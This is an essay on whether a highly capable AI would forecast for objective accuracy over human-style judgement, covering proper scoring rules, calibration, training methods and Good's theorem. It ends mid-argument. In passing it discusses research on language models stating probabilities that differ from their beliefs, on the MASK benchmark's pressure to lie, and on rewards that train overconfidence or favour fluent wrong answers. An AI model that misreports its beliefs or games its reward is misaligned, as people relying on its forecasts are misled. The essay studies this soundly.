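# Would a highly capable AI put objective accuracy before human-style judgement when it makes predictions?

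## The claim and the premises it needs

Forecasting means putting probabilities on events whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know. People do it with a mixture of experience, intuition and calculation. Researchers now also use language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Many people expect a capable enough AI with plenty of data to forecast for accuracy alone, without relying on human intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a version of this view. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) recalled that a novelist had asked him how a robot would differ from people, and that he had answered that it would reason far better statistically and care less for stories. He also expected machines to be free of noise, his word for one person giving different answers to the same case on different days.

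The expectation rests on several claims, which an example helps to separate. Suppose that on 1 October someone asks whether two governments at war will sign a ceasefire by 31 December. An analyst who has covered the region for twenty years puts the probability at 40%. The delegations have begun to quarrel over wording, which in her experience happens shortly before they sign. She could not say how much weight she gave to this or any other factor.

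A computer system instead starts with a base rate. In this invented example, the parties signed a ceasefire within three months in 20 of 100 comparable wars, so the base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Talks have now opened, and in past wars open talks were three times as common where a ceasefire followed as where none did. The system therefore multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 4, or about 43%. Fresh troops have also reached the front, which was half as common where a ceasefire followed as where none did. This lowers the odds to 3 to 8, so the system predicts a ceasefire with a probability of about 27%. The calculation assumes that talks and troop movements are independent given the outcome. If they tend to occur together, the system has counted some of its evidence twice.

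Both answers are forecasts, meaning probabilities given to an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know. The date in the question matters because an event that has not happened by then counts as a "no". In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked language models about that year's Middle East conflict while the fighting went on, and noted that the true answer to some questions was "not yet" rather than a definite no. Objective accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens, measured by a stated score and not by anyone's approval. Human-style judgement is weighing the case as a whole, from experience and intuition, without an explicit formula, as the analyst did.

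People do not always work like the analyst, or machines like the system. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers to forecast world events, ran a randomised trial of a one-hour training module. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the module taught probabilistic reasoning and the "outside view", which means starting from how often similar things have happened. Instructions for AI forecasters are much like that module. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) has the model start with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case. The prompt in *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, adds a check for shocks such as a surprise declaration of war, and for political questions it ranks vote counts, logistics and signs of intent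 above market prices. People wrote these instructions, which largely describe what good human forecasters do.

An AI forecaster does not always follow a fixed formula either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches the web and, after each search, revises a probability and a short summary of its evidence. One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05, reasoning that attempts at renaming usually fail. It rose to 0.65 after finding that the US president had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through seven inconclusive steps. Then, with no new search result, it combined two facts it already had (the site's maps were static images, and such sites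 take years to update) and submitted 0.28. The site did not make the change in time. The model used a base rate in this run, but nobody could write its last step as a formula.

Murphy also tested the formula by replaying the same evidence for 80 questions. He had a language model rate how typical each finding would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then combined the ratings by Bayes' rule, the rule behind the odds calculation above. On a scale from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% earns 50, the best explicit version scored 65.7 and the model's own all-at-once updating scored 70.4. He had tuned the explicit version on the same questions, which should have favoured it. The sample is small and the inputs to the formula were themselves a model's ratings, so the result counts against this way of making the analysis explicit, not against Bayes' rule. It is still a reason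 not to equate AI prediction with explicit analysis.

### What "human-style" can mean

"Human-style judgement" can refer to a forecasting method, the content of a forecast, or the standard for evaluating it. The method is intuition, in which the forecaster considers the whole case and a number comes to mind. The content is the answer a person would give, however the forecaster got there. The standard is human approval, so a forecast counts as good when people approve of it.

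A program can easily have one of these features without another. It could learn to reproduce the analyst's 40% through plain regression on her past columns, which would give the human answer without the intuition. Another program could arrive at 12% through pattern recognition that no one can put into words, so its method would be something like the human one but its answer would differ. A third could compute base rates without error while its developers pick, from several versions, the one whose forecasts readers find most convincing. Human approval would then still determine which forecasts it gives, even though its method is very unlike the analyst's.

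Kahneman expected machines to keep using human-style intuition. Speaking about programs that play the board game Go, he said that AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1, his name for fast, automatic thinking (Fortune, 2017). This is consistent with the robot that cares little for stories, because a machine can work by quick recognition without the noise and narrative of human judgement.

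There is some evidence that forecasting models form a forecast before they write out any reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a model trained for forecasting answer without reasoning first. It mostly gave the same answer, with the same confidence, as it would have given after reasoning, which improved accuracy by a real but small amount. It is debatable whether the early answer counts as intuition, but the written analysis mostly refined a forecast that already existed.

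An AI that puts objective accuracy first has to stop judging its predictions by whether people would approve of them, because it cannot satisfy both standards when they conflict. It can still reason the way people do, and it should depart from their predictions only when it can make more accurate ones.

### Prediction, steering and report

Predicting means saying what will happen, and steering means acting to bring about a particular outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that "Accuracy converges; steering does not." Two minds that have the same information and become very good at prediction will tend towards the same predictions, because there is one reality to check them against. But skill at steering does not determine which outcome a mind steers towards. Two equally skilled generals on opposite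 sides may still want opposite things.

The supplement uses Aesop's fox to illustrate the harm in mixing prediction with steering. The fox cannot reach the grapes and concludes that they were sour, so his failure to steer has distorted his prediction. He loses out if he later turns down the same grapes when he could easily get them.

The argument from convergence is good, but it supports less than people sometimes take from it. It concerns the probabilities minds converge on and leaves open how they arrive at them, so it gives no reason to think that intuition will disappear. It also assumes a mind that is getting better at prediction, and whether a mind works at that is a matter of steering. Even according to the supplement, good predictions require experiments, plans and choices about what to think about next. In the ceasefire case, which archives to search and whether to spend another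 hour searching depend on what the system is for.

Steering also affects what the system says. Its belief is the probability that guides its actions, and its report is the probability it gives to someone else. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the computer scientist above) used this distinction in his account of what makes a forecast good. According to the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research's summary, a forecast can be good because it matches the forecaster's best judgement (consistency), matches what happens (quality), or helps someone to decide (value). A dry-season forecast of clear skies over the Sahara has high quality and hardly any value. An analyst who believes there is a 40% chance that the two sides will sign, but tells her editor 60%, has failed at consistency even if they do sign.

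Researchers have had to find a test for what a language model believes, because the meaning of "believes" is less settled for models than for people. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, worked in three fields, including the forecasting of social-science experiments. In each field, they gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From the answers to some of the requests, they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, which they used to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. A capable model therefore behaves much as if it held a degree of belief, and the probability it states is a fairly good measure of that belief.

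A fairly good measure of a model's belief can still miss part of it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred ceasefires a 30% chance but bets on only some of them, and those happen more often than the rest. Its bets then contain information that the stated 30% lacks, so the 30% did not express its whole belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for lying. It first pressures a model to make a false statement, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure and compares the answers with the statement. It defines a model as honest when its statement matches its belief and accurate when its belief matches the fact, so a model can be honest but wrong, or well informed but lying.

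Sarfati and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a forecasting model's internal activity. The classifiers' estimates of whether a forecast was right were much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. Estimates are well calibrated when their probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Because the researchers fitted the classifiers to known outcomes, the result shows that information about whether a forecast was right was present in the model, but not that the model believed one thing and said another.

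### How developers train a language model

Training comes in two stages. In the first, developers take a large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have the model predict each token from those before it by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve that score. Over many such steps, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how people argue.

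The score in this stage is objective, but it measures how accurately the AI predicts text. If a columnist in an old newspaper expected a ceasefire that never came, the AI scores best on that column by predicting the mistaken forecast.

In the second stage, developers train the model further on examples of good responses and then, usually, by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In outcome-based training, developers ask the model questions whose answers lie beyond its training text and reward its forecasts according to what happened. Sarfati and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on being right, a confident mistake gets the same reward as a cautious one, so a model can become more accurate but worse calibrated. One remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the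 square of the gap between the model's stated confidence and the result.

In approval-based training, the reward comes from people who rate answers, or from a second model that imitates their ratings. For example, a rater compares two forecasts about the ceasefire, and their preference determines the reward. The rater may well prefer the more accurate forecast, but the reward doesn't depend on what actually happens, so a fluent, confident answer can earn the higher reward even if it is wrong. Developers can use both kinds of reward on one model.

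### The five premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument that a highly capable AI would put objective accuracy before human-style judgement needs the following.

1. Accuracy has one clear meaning. If this is false, two systems can both put accuracy first and still disagree about which forecast is better.
2. The AI's goals, and the rule by which it turns goals and beliefs into acts, reward accurate beliefs. If this is false, the system has no reason to spend effort on accuracy, however well it could do.
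3. With much data and computing power, explicit analysis beats human-style judgement at an acceptable cost. If this is false, a system that cares about accuracy will go on using intuition, and will be right to.
4. Training produces a system that works this way. If this is false, the argument describes an ideal reasoner and not the models that developers build.
5. The system reports what it believes. If this is false, its beliefs may be excellent and the people who read its forecasts will not get the benefit.

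The third premise has the longest record of evidence. Simple statistical models often predict better than experts do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, Camerer traces this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. But that evidence compares formulas with people, whereas an AI would be choosing between a formula and its own holistic judgement. The AI has read far more than any clinician, and its judgement may have different faults. In Kevin Murphy's small test, the holistic judgement did better than the formula.

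The argument for the full claim is weaker than any single premise suggests, because all five must hold. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent should give the full claim only about a 33% chance. The premises are surely not independent (training that rewards accurate reports will tend to produce accurate beliefs too), so this figure is only an illustration. Some versions of the claim need fewer premises. A claim only about the accuracy of the AI's beliefs does not need the fifth, and a claim that allows the AI to use either a formula or something like intuition does not need the third.

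## How accuracy is measured, and what a score leaves open

The first premise is that accuracy has one clear meaning, and whether it does depends on how people turn forecasts and outcomes into a score. In 1950 the meteorologist George Brier proposed a score for forecasts such as "the chance of rain is 30%". Let p be the stated probability and x the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of one forecast is

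(p − x)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. If the forecast gave an event probability p, the score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

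### Why an honest report is the best one

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and wonders what number p to report. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what she reports, and (p − q)² is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. If her belief is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Her expected log score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which also gives p = q. With the same belief, she expects −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9.

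A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* considers an AI whose reward is the probability it gave to the right answer. If the AI thinks one answer is 80% likely, an honest report earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second product.) Claiming to be 100% sure earns 0.80, so this reward would train the AI to exaggerate. Counting the percentage of correct answers has a milder fault. It depends only on whether each forecast fell on the right side of 50%,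 so forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore classes it as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best possible average score, but so do many dishonest ones.

Another problem with using trading profit to measure accuracy is that a trader can raise profits by betting heavily on near-certain events without predicting anything better. This is partly why *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the Brier score.

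For a strictly proper score to encourage honest forecasts, the forecaster also has to care about the score. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that organisers rarely pay forecasters according to their scores outside the laboratory. Most run competitions and rank the entrants. Suppose two forecasters both think an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a prize goes to whoever scores better on that one question. If both report 0.7, they tie. If one reports 0.9 instead, her expected score gets worse, but she wins the prize whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 70% likely.

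### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires both calibration, the match between probabilities and frequencies, and discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that will not. Suppose that 20 of 100 wars had a ceasefire, and that three analysts had forecast whether each war would have one. Each analyst gave one probability to a group of 20 wars, of which 12 had a ceasefire, and one probability to the other 80, of which 8 did.

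| Analyst | Forecast for the 20 wars | Forecast for the 80 wars | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| David | 60% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Elena | 90% | 40% | 0.21 |

Clara is perfectly calibrated, but she gave only the base rate, which tells readers nothing about any particular war. David is also perfectly calibrated, and he identified the wars in which a ceasefire was likely. Elena identified the same wars, but her probabilities are so far from the actual frequencies that she scores worse than Clara. Even so, Elena's forecasts are easier to fix than Clara's. A reader who knows Elena's record can recover David's forecasts by treating her 90% as 60% and her 40% as 10%, but would have to learn more about the wars to improve Clara's.

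Gneiting and Raftery say the aim of forecasting is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. A sharp forecast here is a probability close to 0 or 1. Historical averages are calibrated but often not sharp.

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce explains why calibration alone cannot measure accuracy. He considers four statements, of which the first two are true and the others false. Someone who gives each of them 50% is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives them 100%, 100%, 10% and 0% is slightly miscalibrated, because the only statement given 10% is false, so statements at that level were true 0% of the time. Yet each of these probabilities is closer to the truth than 50%, and the Brier score is better, at 0.0025 against 0.25.

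A person who cared only about calibration would sometimes have to ignore evidence. In Joyce's example, someone gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50% and 50%, with good evidence for the first two. He then learns that exactly two are true, but not which. The sensible response is to lower the last two. But to be certain of perfect calibration, he would have to ignore his evidence and lower the first two to 50%, because exactly half of the statements are true.

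Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because the expected score depends on how uncertain the events are. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability q expects a score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an event she thinks 50% likely and less than 0.05 for one she thinks 95% likely. A system can therefore score better than a person just by answering easier questions. Gneiting and Raftery describe a common correction, the skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical average. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, but for the Brier version the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

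### What accuracy requires of a set of beliefs

A score can also show that a set of beliefs is faulty before anyone knows what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 both to a ceasefire happening and to it not happening. Her summed squared error will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not there is a ceasefire. If she had given each 0.5, the sum would be 0.50 in both cases. So she can know, without any evidence about the war, that different probabilities would have been more accurate.

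Joyce gives a similar case, in which credences (degrees of belief) of 0.6 in an event and 0.2 in its negation are less accurate than 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not the event happens. This can be shown on a graph with the credence in the event on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other. The two possible truths are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the line between them contains every pair that adds up to 1. For any point off that line, the nearest point on it is closer to both corners.

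Joyce proves the same for any number of statements and any accuracy measure that meets his six conditions. Under any such measure, every set of credences that breaks the laws of probability is less accurate than some set that obeys them, whichever statements turn out to be true. One condition is that moving a credence closer to the truth, with the others fixed, always improves accuracy. Another is that if two sets of credences are equally accurate, swapping the weights in a weighted average of them doesn't change the average's accuracy.

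Earlier arguments for the laws of probability relied on bets. A person whose probabilities break these laws will accept a set of bets on which she is sure to lose money. Critics answered that losing money is a practical problem and has nothing to do with whether beliefs are true. Joyce's argument relies only on the aim of being accurate, so it is directly relevant to an AI with that aim.

Maher (2002), in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, replied that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Later versions of the proof avoid this dispute by assuming different conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the measure need only be continuous and strictly proper. Then for every set of credences that violates the laws of probability, some other set is more accurate in all circumstances,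 and this is never true of a set that satisfies those laws. However, anyone who uses these versions must argue that the measure should be strictly proper.

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that the guarantee of greater accuracy doesn't always lead to the credences that the evidence supports. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These add up to more than 1, so under the Brier score some other pair is more accurate however the coin lands. But every such pair changes the 0.7, which is the number she has good evidence for. If she keeps it and lowers her credence in tails, she does worse when the coin lands tails, and if she raises it, she does worse when the coin lands heads. She could choose 0.7 and 0.3, which fits the evidence and obeys the laws of probability, but that pair isn't certain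 to be more accurate than hers.

The argument proves that the probabilities should be coherent, meaning that they fit together, but not that they are close to the truth. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire 0.01 and no ceasefire 0.99 is coherent. If the parties sign, she is about as wrong as anyone can be, and far less accurate than an incoherent forecaster who gave 0.9 and 0.2. A rational AI would have reason to remove incoherence wherever it could do so easily, but this alone would not make it a good forecaster. The argument also assumes that holding a belief does not change the event, which is false for forecasts that influence their own outcomes.

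### When scores disagree

Every strictly proper score gives forecasters their best expected result when they report the probability they actually believe, but two such scores can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose Anna gives two events probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Ben gives both 0.29, and both events happen. Anna's Brier score is 0.490 and Ben's is 0.504, so Anna was slightly more accurate by that measure. But her log score is −2.31 and his is −1.24, which makes Ben much more accurate. The Brier penalty for one forecast cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no limit and, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes, is infinite for someone who was certain and wrong.

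Such reversals occur with real forecasts, though researchers used to think they hardly mattered in practice. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared the rankings of 10 volunteers who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between their ranks on the Brier score and on the log score was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The forecaster who came third on the Brier score came last on the log score, because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. The winner on the log score came fourth on the Brier score. The forecaster who came sixth on the Brier score won under another strictly proper score, chosen to put weight on high-probability forecasts. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, and Merkle and Steyvers note that rankings may be more stable in larger groups.

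Considering how people use forecasts helps explain the disagreement. In a hypothetical town, every household would lose the same amount in a flood and could prevent the loss by moving its furniture upstairs. A household for which this costs 10% of the loss should move its furniture whenever the probability of a flood is above 10%, while one for which it costs 60% should wait for a probability above 60%. If a flood comes, every household whose threshold was above the forecast loses furniture it could have saved. If none comes, every household whose threshold was below the forecast has moved its furniture unnecessarily. For households with thresholds spaced evenly between 0 and 100%, the average avoidable loss, as a share of the flood loss, is half the Brier score.

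The log score results from a town where many more households have thresholds near 0% or 100%. Thresholds near 1% count about 25 times as much as thresholds near 50%. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events corresponds to some distribution of thresholds. Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much each decision counts. Someone who worries about rare disasters has a reason to prefer the log score, because it can score forecasts of 1% and 0.01% very differently.

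*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* argues that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to evaluate predictions, the log score, because its total doesn't depend on how the questions are divided up. Asking about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground separately gives the same total as asking about all four combinations at once.

Anna and Ben's forecasts show that this is a real advantage. Suppose that, instead of being scored on each event separately, they are asked one question with four possible answers (both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither), and each multiplies their probabilities as if the events were independent. The Brier score for a question with several answers adds up the squared errors on all of them. Anna gets 1.94 and Ben 1.18, so Ben is now ahead, although neither has changed their beliefs. On the log score, he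 is ahead both times. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, also prefers the log score to the Brier score (a quadratic rule) for ranking forecasters.

But the log score gives no credit for a near miss, which some people see as a drawback. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) explains that, with three or more possible answers, it is the only proper score (apart from rescaling) that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. Suppose two people are asked how many stars are on the flag of Suriname, which has one. Both are certain that it isn't one. The first is sure that there are two, and the second thinks that two and three are equally likely. The philosopher Graham Oddie holds that being sure of two is closer to the truth. The log score is equally bad for both, and the Brier score is actually worse for the person who was sure of two.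 Atmospheric scientists have had similar worries about forecasts of quantities, and Gneiting and Raftery describe scores that give credit for probability placed near the right value. That seems sensible for temperature or rainfall, but it doesn't help with a yes-or-no question such as whether a ceasefire will happen.

Part of the first premise survives. If one forecaster has all the information another has and more, and uses it perfectly, she expects to do at least as well as him under every proper score. Given what she knows, her own probability is the best one to report, and his is only one of the alternatives. Proper scores therefore agree about ideal forecasters, but they disagree about forecasters who know different things or make different kinds of mistakes, as all real forecasters do. A developer with limited computing power has to decide which mistakes a system should avoid, and so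 must also choose between scores. That is why it was useful to train one model on five of them and compare the results.

A score also doesn't determine which questions are worth answering. A forecaster can get an excellent average by predicting only that the sun will rise. Joyce calls accuracy "only one virtue among many" in a set of beliefs, and notes that people also want their beliefs to be informative and well justified. Combining scores across many questions requires deciding how much each question counts, because few people care as much about the number of blades of grass on a lawn as about the constants of physics.

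### Why more data may not bring agreement

Two capable forecasters with the same evidence, judged by the same score, can still reach different probabilities if they started from different assumptions. In 1996, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all logically possible worlds with equal weight, every learning method gets the same proportion of answers right on cases it has not yet seen. His results are known as the "no free lunch" theorems.

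Suppose it has rained on each of the last five days. Only two six-day sequences begin this way, one ending with rain and one without. If all sequences were equally likely, predicting more rain and predicting that the rain will stop would be right equally often on average, and the best policy under the Brier score would be to answer 50% every time.

The theorems show that data alone do not produce a forecast. They do not show that learning is hopeless, because they give every sequence equal weight, which is itself a strange assumption that makes the past no guide to the future. Every successful method starts with assumptions about which patterns are likely to continue, and it succeeds because the world happens to fit them. Bayesians express such assumptions as a prior, the probabilities a forecaster assigns before seeing the evidence.

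In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more encouraging result about two forecasters who see the same growing body of evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will get ever closer.

Ada, Boris and Carl are predicting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Ada starts out as though she had already seen one head and one tail, and Boris as though he had seen 40 heads and 10 tails. After ten tosses with six heads, Ada puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 58% and Boris puts it at 77%. After a thousand tosses with 600 heads, they are at 60% and 61%. Carl is certain that the coin is fair, which violates the condition on priors, so he will say 50% however many tosses he sees.

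Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't specify how long opinions take to merge. Suppose a country will adopt a new voting system in 2030. Two forecasters agree about everything before then, but one gives a 90% chance that the old voting patterns will persist under the new system and the other gives 10%. Neither has ruled anything out, so their opinions will eventually merge. But if nothing that happens before 2030 bears on the question, they will disagree until the first elections under the new system, however much they read. Large amounts of data help most when the future consists of many cases like those of the past, and least with rare or unprecedented events, which are often the ones people most want forecasts of.

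This limits the claim in the supplement that minds with the same information converge as they get better at prediction. They do converge on questions where they can keep correcting themselves against new outcomes. But on a question with few precedents, two systems could both be coherent and well calibrated on everything anyone has tested, and one could still give a ceasefire a 20% chance while the other gives it 45%. One of these forecasts will get the better score when the outcome is known. Until then, scores can't settle which forecast to prefer, so the choice takes a judgement about which prior is more reasonable.

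### Questions that never resolve

Not every prediction can be scored. If a mediator stayed through a negotiation, nobody can find out whether the parties would have signed had he resigned. A prediction about the year 2100 can be checked eventually, but too late to correct today's forecasters. Other predictions are so vague that people disagree afterwards about whether they came true.

Questions that resolve slowly can distort a score computed before they do. *Foresight Arena* averages the Brier score, where lower is better, over the prediction markets that have resolved by the time of scoring. That is reasonable if the markets close on fixed dates, but it would be badly misleading for questions such as "Will there be a ceasefire by 31 December?", which can resolve early only as a yes. Suppose there are 100 such questions and a ceasefire comes in 20 of them, 12 by the middle of November. Scores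 computed then would cover only those 12 questions, all with the answer yes. A forecaster who said 90% every time would score 0.01, and one who said 20% would score 0.64. On 1 January, once all 100 questions have resolved, their scores would be 0.65 and 0.16 respectively.

When there is no outcome to check forecasts against, one can compare forecasters with each other. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) builds a method for this on proper scoring rules and applies it to the peer review of scientific papers, where nobody ever observes a paper's true quality. The method may well encourage people to say what they think, but without an outcome it can only compare reports with other reports, which brings the standard closer to human opinion and further from objective accuracy. Coherence is a better check in one respect, since it requires neither an outcome nor anyone's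 agreement. If a system gives 60% to an event in 2100 and 60% to its not happening, anyone can point out the mistake today. However, a system can pass this check and still be completely wrong.

An AI trained on outcomes can learn only from questions that resolve, and mostly from those that resolve soon. The accuracy of its forecasts about the distant future depends on how well the methods it learned from those questions work over longer periods.

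### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot keep values out of their conclusions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

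The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives figures that show how this works, although it uses them for another purpose and counts only the value of believing truly or falsely. Suppose someone thinks a statement is 65% likely to be true. If she gains 2 points for believing a truth and loses 3 for believing a falsehood, believing the statement earns her 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25 points on average, so she should believe it. If she gains 1 and loses 2, the average is −0.05, so she should suspend judgement. Her evidence and probability estimate are the same in both cases. An AI that has to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" is in the same position, so two equally accurate systems could give different answers because they, or their developers, weigh errors differently.

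Richard Jeffrey, also a philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The pharmacist and the buckle manufacturer can then apply their own thresholds to the same number, which is a strong reason to ask an AI for probabilities instead of verdicts. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 27% chance is doing what Jeffrey described, and does not have to judge whether it is worse to prepare for a ceasefire that never comes or to be surprised by one that does.

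Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that to say a hypothesis has probability 0.27 is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is 0.27, so the same problem arises again. This doesn't seem to follow, because a forecaster can have a degree of belief and report it without first accepting a theory about what that degree ought to be.

From 2000 onwards, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas made a stronger case by looking at choices that shape the data before anyone calculates a probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to decide which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and experts disagreed about the same slides. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours will raise more false alarms, while one who doesn't will miss more real dangers.

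Forecasts of political events involve similar choices. The 20% base rate in the ceasefire example depended on which 100 wars someone judged comparable. Leaving out civil wars might have given 30%. Jeffrey could answer that the forecaster should also put probabilities on these choices and average over them, and a system with a lot of computing power could take this much further than a person can. But every average requires its own list of alternatives and weights, and each further step takes time. At some point the system has to take something for granted, and how early it can reasonably do so depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

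## Which goals and decision rules make accurate beliefs worth having

An AI could measure the accuracy of its forecasts perfectly and still have no reason to improve them. Whether it has a reason depends on its goals and its rule for choosing between acts, which are the subject of the second premise. The best argument that it does comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that a standard kind of agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds the idea earlier, in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

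### Good's theorem

An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest probability-weighted value. Suppose it can either take a bet that pays 100 if an event S happens and loses 80 if it does not, or decline and get 0. It gives S a probability of 0.5, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, and the agent accepts.

Now suppose the agent can first run a free test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not S will happen. Half the time the test comes out positive. S then has a probability of 0.8 and the bet is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 64. The other half of the time it comes out negative and the bet is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 80 = −44, so the agent declines and gets 0. Before it sees the result, it expects 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 0 = 32. That is 22 more than it expects without the test, so it should pay up to 22 for the test.

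The whole gain comes from negative results, because after a positive one the agent does what it would have done without the test. A perfect test would be worth 40. A test that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because the bet would still have an expected value of 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 80 = 1 after a negative result, so the agent would bet either way.

The general proof is short. Write V(A | e) for the expected utility of act A after the agent has seen result e, and P(e) for the probability of that result. The best the agent can do without looking is

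max over A of [ Σ P(e) V(A | e) ]

because an act's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result. If it looks first, it can expect

Σ P(e) [ max over A of V(A | e) ]

In the first expression the AI has to choose one act for all results, while in the second it can choose a different act for each. The second expression can't be smaller, because the AI could still choose the same act every time. The second expression is larger if there is any chance of a result that would make another act better.

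Evidence rarely makes anything certain. A forecaster who reads that talks have resumed, for example, has to allow for the reporter being wrong. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to agents whose evidence only shifts their probabilities.

The other assumptions of Good's theorem matter more. Finding the evidence and thinking about it must use no resources, but both take time. The agent has to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Looking at the evidence must not change the payoffs or the event being predicted. For example, a house buyer who orders a survey may alert the seller to her interest and end up paying more. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the reason in the proof's presuppositions.

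Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that gives up paperclips to stay ignorant, even though paperclips are all it wants. Yesterday, someone who can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly from its program gave it 100 paperclips if they foresaw that it would hand one back at the end of today, and nothing otherwise. This morning, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to stop the predictor from telling it the prediction. If it learns the prediction, it won't hand a paperclip back, because doing so could only lose it one. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand one back, because it will treat doing so as a sign that it already has the 100. It therefore expects 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips if it stays ignorant and none if it learns the prediction.

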